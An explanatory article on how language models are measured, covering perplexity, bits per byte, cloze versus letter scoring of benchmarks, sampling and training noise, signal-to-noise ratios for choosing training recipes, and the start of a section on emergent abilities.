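# Perplexity and downstream task accuracy as measures of language models

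## What perplexity and benchmark accuracy measure

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next piece. People compare these models in two main ways. They measure how well each model predicts text that wasn't in its training data, and report the result as a loss or a perplexity. They also test each model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report its downstream accuracy, the share it answers correctly. Accuracy is closer to what people want from a model, but perplexity usually changes more smoothly from one model to the next, and anyone with access to a model's probabilities can compute it on any text. Both numbers depend on choices that often go unreported when scores are published.

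### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Language models process text as tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single characters. A separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large corpus and adjust its weights so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. During pretraining, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and score them to see how the run is going.

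Held-out data is text that developers keep out of training and use only for measurement. A model can memorise parts of its training corpus, so a low loss on that corpus proves little. Outsiders can't choose what a developer holds out, but they can use text too new to have been in the training data. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov scored the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all from after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

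Suppose a text has t tokens, x₁ to xₜ, and the model gives each token xᵢ a probability p on the basis of the tokens before it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

loss = −(1/t) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = exp(loss)

Loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Papers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity, and they always rank models the same way on the same tokens. A model that split its probability evenly among k candidates at every token, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of k. A small change in loss, in nats, approximately equals the fractional change in perplexity, so reducing loss by 0.05 nats reduces perplexity by about 5%.

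The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats to the total, a token given one in a hundred adds 4.6, and a token given zero adds infinity. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is otherwise. This is because perplexity counts every token of the text, including those that no user would care about.

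Because the loss is an average per token, it depends on how many tokens the tokenizer splits the text into. For example, two models with different tokenizers may split the same 400-byte passage (400 characters in plain English text) into different numbers of tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 100 | 80 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
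| Loss over the whole passage | 200 nats | 192 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.721 | 0.692 |

Model B has the higher perplexity but predicts the passage better. Its tokens are longer, so each one is harder to predict, but there are fewer of them. B's total loss over the passage is 8 nats lower, so it gives this exact text about 3,000 times the probability that A does.

The last row of the table avoids the problem by dividing by something that no tokenizer can change. Bits per byte, or BPB, is the total negative log-probability of the text in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes:

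BPB = (loss × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

BPB is also a compression rate. An ideal coding scheme would compress the 400 bytes to about 36 using model A's probabilities, and to a little under 35 using model B's. In this sense, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text.

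Taylor and McCoy correct for the tokenizer but keep perplexity as the unit. They divide each model's total loss by the number of tokens that a chosen reference tokenizer produces. In the example above, with A's tokenizer as the reference, B's 192 nats over 100 tokens give a perplexity of 6.8, against 7.4 for A. They then applied the correction to published models on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 as the reference. The Mixtral tokenizer splits this text into 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's does, and the correction raises the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B by 21.6%, from 4.10 to 4.99. Before the correction, Mixtral 8x7B has a lower perplexity than Google's Gemma 3 27B (4.10 against 4.74), but after it Mixtral's is higher (4.99 against 4.90). Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B also change places. A gap of this size between raw perplexities from two model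 families therefore supports no conclusion. Both corrections remove the tokenizer's token count from the comparison, but the models must still be tested on the same text.

### How a base model takes a test

Four benchmarks recur in work on this subject. The counts for the multiple-choice ones come from *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for scoring base models that specifies details that other evaluations do not.

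| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge | Grade-school science questions, nearly all with four options | 2,376 and 1,172 | about 25% |
| HellaSwag | The start of an everyday scene; pick the most plausible of four continuations | 10,042 | 25% |
| MMLU | Four-option questions from 57 academic and professional subjects | 14,042 | 25% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic problems in words, with no options | 1,319 | near 0% |

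On GSM8K, the model must write out a solution, and the evaluator checks the final number. Small base models mostly fail at this kind of task, which is one reason developers rely on multiple choice early in training. A base model can take a multiple-choice test without writing anything. The evaluator reads the probabilities the model gives to the options and counts the most probable one as its answer. There are two ways to do this, and they can give very different scores.

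In cloze scoring, the model receives only the question, without the list of answer options. For an ARC question about what the Earth's core mostly consists of, the evaluator appends "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" in turn and computes the probability of each as a continuation. Longer answers are at a disadvantage because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.10 and each token of a two-token answer has a probability of 0.25. The two-token answer then has a total probability of 0.0625 and ranks lower. Length normalisation divides the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters. Dividing by tokens ranks the two-token answer higher.

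A third correction compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:". It helps when the right option uses unusual words, such as "Whirlpool bath" instead of "Bathtub". Gu and colleagues tested all of these corrections, as well as no correction, on 15 base models. Normalising by characters gave the best HellaSwag score for every model, but on ARC-Challenge the comparison with the bare prompt gave the best score for two thirds of them. Any reported cloze score therefore has to include the correction used.

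Letter scoring lists the options in the prompt, labelled A to D, and compares only the probabilities of the four letters. This lets the model weigh the options against each other, and it can handle "none of the above", which cloze scoring cannot. But the model must first learn the format. Gu and colleagues followed one 7-billion-parameter model through pretraining and found that its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already informative. Later the cloze score levelled off and the letter score overtook it. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of their 15 models were near chance with letter scoring but above chance with cloze scoring. The strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% with letter scoring and 69.0% with cloze scoring.

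The kind of question matters as well as the strength of the model. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, scored 22 models both ways, without giving them any solved examples first. The averages were:

| Benchmark | Letter scoring | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |

HellaSwag tests how well a model continues a text, which is what pretraining teaches, and listing the options by letter interferes with that. Solved examples in the prompt narrow these gaps but usually don't close them. Gaps of 20 to 36 points are far larger than most differences developers want to detect, and two scores for the same benchmark may differ only because of the question format. For example, published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 3 8B include a letter score of 78.6% and a cloze score of 60.2%, both with 25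 solved examples in the prompt.

The rule in *OLMES* is to score every model with both the cloze and letter methods and keep the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, follows this rule. It is fair to both weak and strong models, but a series of scores from small models to large ones may switch from cloze to letter scoring partway through.

Whichever format the evaluator uses, accuracy records only whether the model ranked the right option first on each question. A model that assigns 26% probability to the right answer and slightly less to each of the others gets the same point as a model that assigns 99% to the right answer. The total score also has sampling error because a test has a limited number of questions.

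Many papers now report both kinds of measure. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, compared a new architecture with the standard one. At 1 billion parameters and equal training data, the new design had lower perplexity on held-out web text (18.81 against 19.79) and higher average multiple-choice accuracy (52.5% against 50.5%), so the measures agree. At 135 million parameters and equal compute, the new design had lower perplexity (30.65 against 31.04) but also slightly lower accuracy (39.4% against 39.5%), though the accuracy difference is too small to show which design is better. On eight of the 20 benchmarks in their suite, every model scored at chance or under 3%, so accuracy was even less useful for comparing them. For some tasks they instead reported the bits per byte (BPB) of the correct answer, which applies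 a measure similar to perplexity to benchmark answers.

### Three decisions

Developers use these measures to choose how to train a model, to forecast how good a larger one will be, and to follow progress over time.

A large training run costs too much to repeat for every candidate recipe, meaning the corpus, filtering, architecture and settings of the run. Developers therefore choose a recipe by training a small model with each candidate and comparing the results, then use the winner for the large run. The absolute scores hardly matter as long as the order is right. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest open test of this practice. It covers 1,050 models, trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds, the random numbers that fix a run's initial weights and the order of its data. Because the researchers also trained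 the large models that a developer would normally skip, they could check how often the small models' results would have led a developer to choose the right corpus.

A forecast has to predict a model's actual score, not only its rank among other models. The usual method is to train a series of small models on one recipe, fit a curve (a scaling law) to their results and extend it to larger models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) did this for a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 benchmarks, first predicting its loss on each task and then converting that loss into accuracy.

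Tracking means comparing models from different years on one scale. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers use perplexity as their common scale and published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the text used as a fixed held-out set from OpenAI's codebase. Tokenizer changes can distort a long series like this, and developers replace their tokenizers every few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect any changes made to a model after pretraining. Kaplan stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn, among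 other things, to solve science problems and write code.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured progress by accuracy. They trained small models on each year's public corpora and methods from 2019 to 2025 to find out whether data or methods had contributed more. They ruled out loss on a fixed text because the models had trained on different corpora, and a text resembling one corpus would favour the models trained on that corpus. They used average accuracy on ten benchmarks instead, which was noisier, and repeated runs with several seeds to compensate.

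### How to judge a metric

Perplexity on a given text and accuracy on a given benchmark are both candidates for these jobs, so researchers need a way to score the metrics themselves. For choosing between recipes they use decision accuracy. Take every pair of recipes, note which of the two the small models favour, note which of the two is better at the large scale, and count how often the answers match:

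decision accuracy = pairs with the same winner at both scales / all pairs

With 25 corpora there are 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs. A decision accuracy of 80% means the small models ranked 240 of them correctly, compared with about 150 for random guessing. Magnusson and colleagues found an accuracy of about 80% when they used models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion.

The 300 pairs are weaker evidence than 300 independent comparisons would be, because they come from only 25 corpora and each corpus appears in 24 of them. If a metric badly misranks one corpus, it can get up to 24 pairs wrong. Decision accuracy also counts all pairs equally. A mistake between two nearly equal corpora hardly matters to the developer, while a mistake between the best and the worst could spoil the large run, but both lower the score by one pair in 300. The true winner is also sometimes uncertain.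 At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between repeated runs reached 2 percentage points for some corpora, so Magnusson and colleagues chose the winner by the average of three seeds. For the closest pairs, some errors must come from chance variation in the large runs, so a score of 100% may be out of reach for any metric.

Rank correlation measures much the same thing as decision accuracy, on a different scale. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, it equals twice the decision accuracy minus one, so 80% accuracy corresponds to a tau of 0.6 and random guessing to 0. Spearman's correlation uses the ranks themselves and gives more weight to recipes ranked far from their correct position. Heineman and colleagues found similar results for their benchmarks with Spearman's correlation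 and decision accuracy, so for most purposes the choice between them is a matter of convenience. For perplexity or BPB, the order has to be reversed because lower values are better.

Forecast error is the difference between the predicted and the actual score. Researchers report it in percentage points (absolute error) or as a share of the actual score (relative error), and the two figures can be very different. If a model is predicted to score 50% but scores 40%, the absolute error is 10 percentage points and the relative error is 25%.

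Forecasts with small errors can still lead developers to choose the wrong training recipe. Suppose two recipes would produce large models with accuracies of 50% and 51%. Forecasts of 51.0% and 50.5% are each within one point, but developers who relied on them would choose the first recipe, which is worse. They would choose the better recipe if the forecasts were 40% and 41%, even though both are 10 points too low.

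## Estimating the noise in an accuracy score

A model's accuracy would be a little different if the benchmark had contained other questions of the same kind, or if the developers had trained the model again with the same recipe. Sampling error is the variation from the choice of questions, and anyone can estimate it from one set of answers. Training noise is the variation from the random parts of a training run: the initial weights, the order of the data, and the checkpoint at which the run happens to stop. Measuring it takes several checkpoints or runs.

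### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The true accuracy p is the share of that whole supply that the model would answer correctly. If the benchmark has n independent questions, the standard error of the score is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Nobody knows p, so in practice the observed score takes its place. On a large benchmark, the range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time. For a model that scores 40%, the formula gives:

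| Number of questions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 164 (HumanEval, a Python coding test) | 3.8 points | 32.5% to 47.5% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 35.7% to 44.3% |
| 1,172 (ARC-Challenge) | 1.4 points | 37.2% to 42.8% |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 0.4 points | 39.2% to 40.8% |

Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many questions.

The formula understates the noise when questions come in related groups. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so the 2,500 questions provide less information than 2,500 unrelated ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between scores within a group. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that this correction raised the standard error on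 MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

Models that write out their answers add another kind of noise, because they usually pick each token at random according to its probability and may answer the same question differently each time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 evaluations of each of nine models on mathematics problems. Changing only the random seed moved scores by 5 to 15 points, on sets so small that one question could be worth 2.5 to 3.3 points. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise, but only up to a limit. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Four answers per question then halve the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of answers can remove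 more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Multiple-choice scores that evaluators compute from a model's probabilities contain no noise from random answers.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 155 | 60 |
| **A wrong** | 45 | 240 |

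A scores 43% and B scores 40%. Each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, and if the two models had taken separate tests, the gap between them would have a standard error of √(2.2² + 2.2²) = 3.1 points. But they took the same test, and on 395 of the questions they did equally well or equally badly. Only the other 105 can favour one model. If A alone is right on b questions and B alone on c, then:

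gap = (b − c) / n

standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 60 and c = 45, the gap is 3.0 points and its standard error is 2.0. The 95% interval, from −1.0 to 7.0 points, includes zero, so the test doesn't show that A is better. Pairing the answers reduced the standard error as much as using 2.3 times as many questions would have. Pairing requires no extra questions, but it does require the answers to individual questions, which published score tables leave out. Miller therefore asks developers to report paired differences and their standard errors alongside the scores.

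Miller also gives an invented example with three benchmarks. One model leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 questions. Its rival leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM. Only the MATH lead is statistically significant, since the paired confidence intervals for the other two leads include zero.

The same reasoning shows how many questions a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the benchmark needs about:

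n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / gap²

Here v is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. Miller calculates that detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. That calculation uses v = 1/9, which assumes that the evaluator scores each question by the probability the model gives to the right answer. Scores of one or zero vary more, and v is 0.21 in the example with 500 questions. With that variance, detecting a true gap of 3 points would take about 1,800 questions. Many improvements that developers look for are smaller than 3 points.

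### Benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions

Intervals of 1.96 standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with a known true accuracy and counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The intervals are least reliable when the score is near 0% or 100%. On a 20-question test, a model that answers every question correctly gets a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain to be 100%, and a model that answers one correctly gets an interval from −5% to 15%.

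Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacement intervals for a single model's score. The Wilson interval is a standard formula for proportions that stays between 0 and 100%. The Bayesian interval is calculated by treating every accuracy as equally likely at first, then updating on the model's answers. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both intervals start at about 84%. For one out of 20, the Wilson interval is 1% to 24%. To compare two models on the same few questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws questions from the test to estimate the error, also underestimated the error on small samples.

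This conflicts with Miller's general advice to use the central limit theorem, but the difference matters only for small tests. At 40% accuracy on 500 questions, the Wilson interval is 35.8% to 44.4%, almost the same as the interval in the table above. Small tests are common, though, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that large benchmarks often consist of subtasks that each need their own error estimate. MMLU, for example, has 57 subjects with an average of about 250 questions each.

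### Noise from training

A developer comparing two training recipes wants to know which will work better in the next run. Sampling error alone can't show this because it leaves out the variation between training runs of the same recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning project in which researchers had ranked recipes on single runs. When they repeated one recipe, changing only the seed, the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggested.

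Pretraining runs are much more expensive to repeat. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each. The runs differed only in their initial weights, and even the order of the data was the same. They found that the standard deviation across seeds was generally well below the 95% interval for sampling error. But that interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the comparison makes training noise look smaller than it is. Dividing their intervals by 1.96 puts both kinds of noise on the same scale:

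| Benchmark | Mean accuracy | Sampling standard error | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7% | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| MMLU, cloze scoring | 37.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU, letter scoring | 25.9% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 29.1% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Training noise, the standard deviation across seeds, is about half the sampling error on the first three and at least as large as the sampling error on the others. If a new seed changed each answer independently, training noise could not exceed the sampling error. So on MMLU with letter scoring and on BIG-Bench Hard, a new seed must change the answers to many questions together.

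These figures give a rough threshold for comparing recipes. On ARC-Challenge, the difference between two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2 = 1.1 points, so about one such pair in 20 would differ by more than 2.2 points. Averaging three runs per recipe reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.65 points. The noise depends on the model and the recipe, and was larger for some of the DataDecide corpora.

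Madaan and colleagues also tested the popular practice of replacing a benchmark with 100 carefully chosen questions to shorten evaluation. This raised the standard deviation across seeds from 0.8 to 1.8 points on ARC-Challenge and from 0.2 to 2.1 on HellaSwag. Such subsets can give a fair estimate of one model's score, but they are unreliable for determining which of two similar models is better.

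### The signal-to-noise ratio

The noise a developer can tolerate depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Heineman and colleagues developed a measure that accounts for both and tested it on 465 models and 30 benchmarks. To find the sources of noise, they trained 20 additional 1-billion-parameter models on one recipe, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. They also compared checkpoints within a single run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by up to 1.7 points, or about 20 questions. A developer who compares only final checkpoints could therefore choose a recipe because its run happened to stop when accuracy was high.

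Benchmarks with a lot of noise between checkpoints also had a lot of noise between runs. Across benchmarks, the correlation (R²) of checkpoint noise was 0.82 with the noise from initial weights and 0.86 with the noise from data order. Heineman and colleagues therefore use the variation among the last checkpoints as a cheap substitute for repeated runs:

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores at its last n checkpoints / mean of those scores

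signal = (highest score − lowest score among the models compared) / mean score of those models

signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) = signal / noise

Suppose 25 models score between 30% and 36% on a benchmark, with a mean of 33%, and each model's score varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.8 points around a similar mean. The means cancel in the SNR, which is 6 / 0.8 = 7.5, so the benchmark can easily separate the best model from the worst. But if the 25 models are evenly spaced, neighbours are only 0.25 points apart, less than a third of the noise, so the order of any two neighbours is close to random.

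Five checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the noise. Heineman and colleagues found that most benchmarks needed about 20 for an estimate accurate to within 20%. Checkpoint noise is correlated with the variation between runs, so it shows which benchmarks are unreliable. But the two may differ in size, so a test of whether one recipe beats another still needs an estimate of the variation between runs.

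Among small models trained on the 25 DataDecide corpora, SNR correlated across benchmarks with the models' decision accuracy in predicting the ranking at 1 billion parameters (R = 0.79), accounting for about 63% of the variation. Neither signal nor noise alone explained decision accuracy. HellaSwag, for example, has little noise, but models trained on different corpora also get similar scores on it. ARC-Challenge has more noise and larger differences between corpora.

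Heineman and colleagues chose this definition of signal from about 20 candidates because it gave the highest correlation, which could exaggerate the result. But defining signal by the relative standard deviation of the models' scores works almost equally well, so the finding doesn't depend on this choice. The exceptions are more important. Here are some of their results, with SNR measured on 1-billion-parameter models and decision accuracy for predictions from models with 150 million parameters:

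| Benchmark | SNR | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 27.9 | 68% |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 93% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 83% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 1.5 | 48% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46% |

Benchmarks with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) predict how models will rank at a larger size no better than chance. A high SNR doesn't guarantee a good prediction, as with TriviaQA, because SNR measures how clearly a benchmark separates models of the same size, and their order may still change as the models grow.

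SNR changes with model size, so developers have to measure it near the size of the models they are deciding about. SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, has an SNR of 8.7 for models comparable to OLMo 2 1B but only 2.0 at the scale of OLMo 2 32B, where strong models score nearly the same. The SNR of a 500-question set of competition mathematics instead rises from 0.9 at 1 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion. Heineman and colleagues' predictions of the 13-billion-parameter model's score also tended to have larger errors on benchmarks where that score varied more between checkpoints (R = 0.65).

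### Reducing noise without giving up accuracy

Heineman and colleagues found that replacing accuracy with the bits per byte of the correct answers raised the signal-to-noise ratio of most benchmarks. Developers who want to keep accuracy can instead raise the ratio by averaging checkpoints, selecting subtasks or adding questions.

Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints requires no extra training. If the checkpoints' errors were independent, averaging five would reduce the noise by more than half. Heineman and colleagues tried this when using models with 60 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion. Averaging checkpoints at both sizes raised decision accuracy from 62% to 77% for the average accuracy over all 30 benchmarks. Averaging only the small models' checkpoints raised it to 69%, so some of the gain came from making the large models' ranking more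 reliable.

Averaging scores across checkpoints made little difference on individual benchmarks. Decision accuracy rose from 71% to 72% on HellaSwag, stayed at 89% on MMLU and fell from 83% to 82% on ARC-Challenge. For an average over several benchmarks with written answers, it fell from 62% to 50%. The gains may be small partly because all checkpoints of a run share the same initial weights and data order, so averaging their scores can't remove the noise from those two sources. Averaging was more consistently useful for stopping runs early. At almost any point in training, a moving average of the scores predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint did.

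Selecting subtasks means dropping the parts of a benchmark that add more noise than signal. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by SNR and added them one at a time, starting with the highest. The top 16 had a higher SNR than the full benchmark and a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher, or about eight more correct pairs out of 300. On AutoBencher, a large set of questions that a language model generated from Wikipedia articles, six subtasks beat the full set by 5 points.

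Bad questions may explain part of this. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, ten were among the 20 subjects with the lowest SNR. This is weak evidence, because about seven would be there by chance. Selecting subjects can also fit chance patterns in the models used, so developers should confirm the gain on other models. A score on 16 subjects also does not measure knowledge across all 57. Madaan and colleagues had less success selecting individual questions. They removed those on which a model's success was least related to its overall score, which reduced the standard error only modestly and shifted the scores. The questions that best separated weak models often did not separate strong ones.

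Adding questions to a benchmark reduces sampling error, but it reduces training noise only up to a point. It averages out changes that affect each question separately, but not changes that move many answers in the same direction. When Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of different sizes from six benchmarks, larger subsets helped at first, but on some benchmarks the gains shrank after about 1,000 questions. A subset of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions had higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, and 300 ARC-Easy questions had less checkpoint noise than the full AutoBencher set of more than 30,000.

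BoolQ, for example, has low sampling error but high checkpoint noise. Near the end of OLMo 2 1B's training, the standard deviation of its BoolQ score was 2.4% of the mean, compared with 0.5% for HellaSwag. A likely reason is that every BoolQ question has the same two possible answers, so a slight change in the model's tendency to answer "yes" can change many answers at once.

Suppose a model scores 70% on a test of 3,000 yes/no questions, which gives a sampling error of 0.8 points. The model is almost undecided on 300 of the questions, and the right answer is "yes" for 200 of these and "no" for 100. If the 300 answers varied independently between checkpoints, the score would have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. But if a small shift towards "yes" changes all 300 from "no" to "yes", the model gains 200 correct answers and loses 100, so its score rises by 3.3 points. With 30,000 questions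 in the same proportions, the sampling error would fall to 0.3 points, but the same shift would still raise the score by 3.3 points.

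## Telling a step in accuracy from a step in ability

A benchmark score sometimes stays near chance through several model sizes and then rises sharply. The models may be improving gradually while the scoring rule hides it, or they may acquire the skill within a short stretch of training. The difference matters when comparing small models, because a finer measurement can show which one is ahead if they are improving gradually, but there may be nothing to measure if none of them has the skill yet.

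### How gradual improvement produces a step

Suppose four models of increasing size answer the same multiple-choice question. The correct option becomes steadily more probable, while the best wrong option stays at 0.30:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Probability of the best wrong option | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
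| Log-probability of the correct option | −1.61 | −1.43 | −1.27 | −1.14 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The log-probability rises with every model, but the score changes only when the correct option becomes more probable than the wrong one. On a benchmark with many questions, the overall score rises gradually if this happens at different model sizes for different questions. If it happens at about the same size for many questions, the overall score jumps.

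Random guessing also hides early progress. A model that reliably answers 2% of four-option questions correctly and picks at random on the rest has an expected score of 26.5%. On 500 questions, the sampling error is about 2 points, so the test can't reliably distinguish this model from one that picks every answer at random.

Exact match produces steps in a different way. Under this rule, the model writes an answer and gets a point only if every token is right. If each of L tokens is right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

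exact-match accuracy = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Suppose a task's answers are ten tokens long and count as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its accuracy on the task is about p^10. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 reduces the average number of wrong tokens per answer from 5 to 2, but task accuracy rises by only 11 points, from 0.1% to 11%. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 removes half as many errors, an average of 1.5 per answer, yet task accuracy rises by 49 points, to 60%. The formula is approximate because one wrong token often leads to another.

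### Wrong options change too

In the first table, the best wrong option kept the same probability. In real models it changes, which makes accuracy hard to predict even when the probability of the correct answer is easy to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied this with five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute across the models of a family. They repeated this at each stage of the calculation that leads to accuracy:

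1. the log-probability of the correct answer as a continuation of the question
2. its probability
3. its share of the total probability of all the listed options
4. accuracy, which is 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise

On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting it to a probability doesn't change the ranks, so that share stayed the same. Dividing the probability by the total for the listed options cut the share to about 40%, and converting to accuracy reduced it further. Part of that last drop is unavoidable, because a score with only two values can't track compute closely. But thresholds can't explain the drop from 90% to 40%, because both scores are continuous.

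Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly also depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options. A correct option with 40% of the probability wins if the other three have 20% each, but loses if one of them has the remaining 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models trained with more compute typically gave more probability to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Among questions whose correct answers had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by orders of magnitude. Averaging over questions doesn't cancel this variation, because moving probability between two wrong options matters only if it puts one of them above or below the correct option.

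The Brier score has the same weakness. It sums the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. It is continuous, but it correlated with compute about as weakly as the correct option's share did. A continuous metric can therefore be hard to predict if it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

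### Why perplexity is smoother

Perplexity depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the actual next tokens, with no threshold and no list of wrong options. Any change in one of those probabilities changes the loss, which is an average over a very large number of tokens.

Suppose the losses of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, and the held-out text has a million tokens. If the tokens were independent, the standard error of the average loss would be 3 / √1,000,000 = 0.003 nats, or about 0.3% of the perplexity.

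Tokens from the same document are not independent, though, and neither are related benchmark questions. A document about an obscure subject, for example, may have high losses throughout. If the text consists of 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the losses of any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.01, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3, to 0.010 nats. Comparing two models on the same text cancels much of this error, as pairing does for benchmark questions.

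The averaging that makes perplexity smooth can also hide a real step in ability. If a model suddenly learns a skill that reduces the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000, the average loss falls by only 0.0002 nats, far less than the standard error. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that averaging token losses obscures information about individual tasks, some of which improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. A smooth perplexity curve is therefore not evidence that each skill develops smoothly.

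### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The paper collects dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models from three families did no better than chance if they had about 10 billion parameters or fewer, but scored well above chance at 70 to 280 billion.

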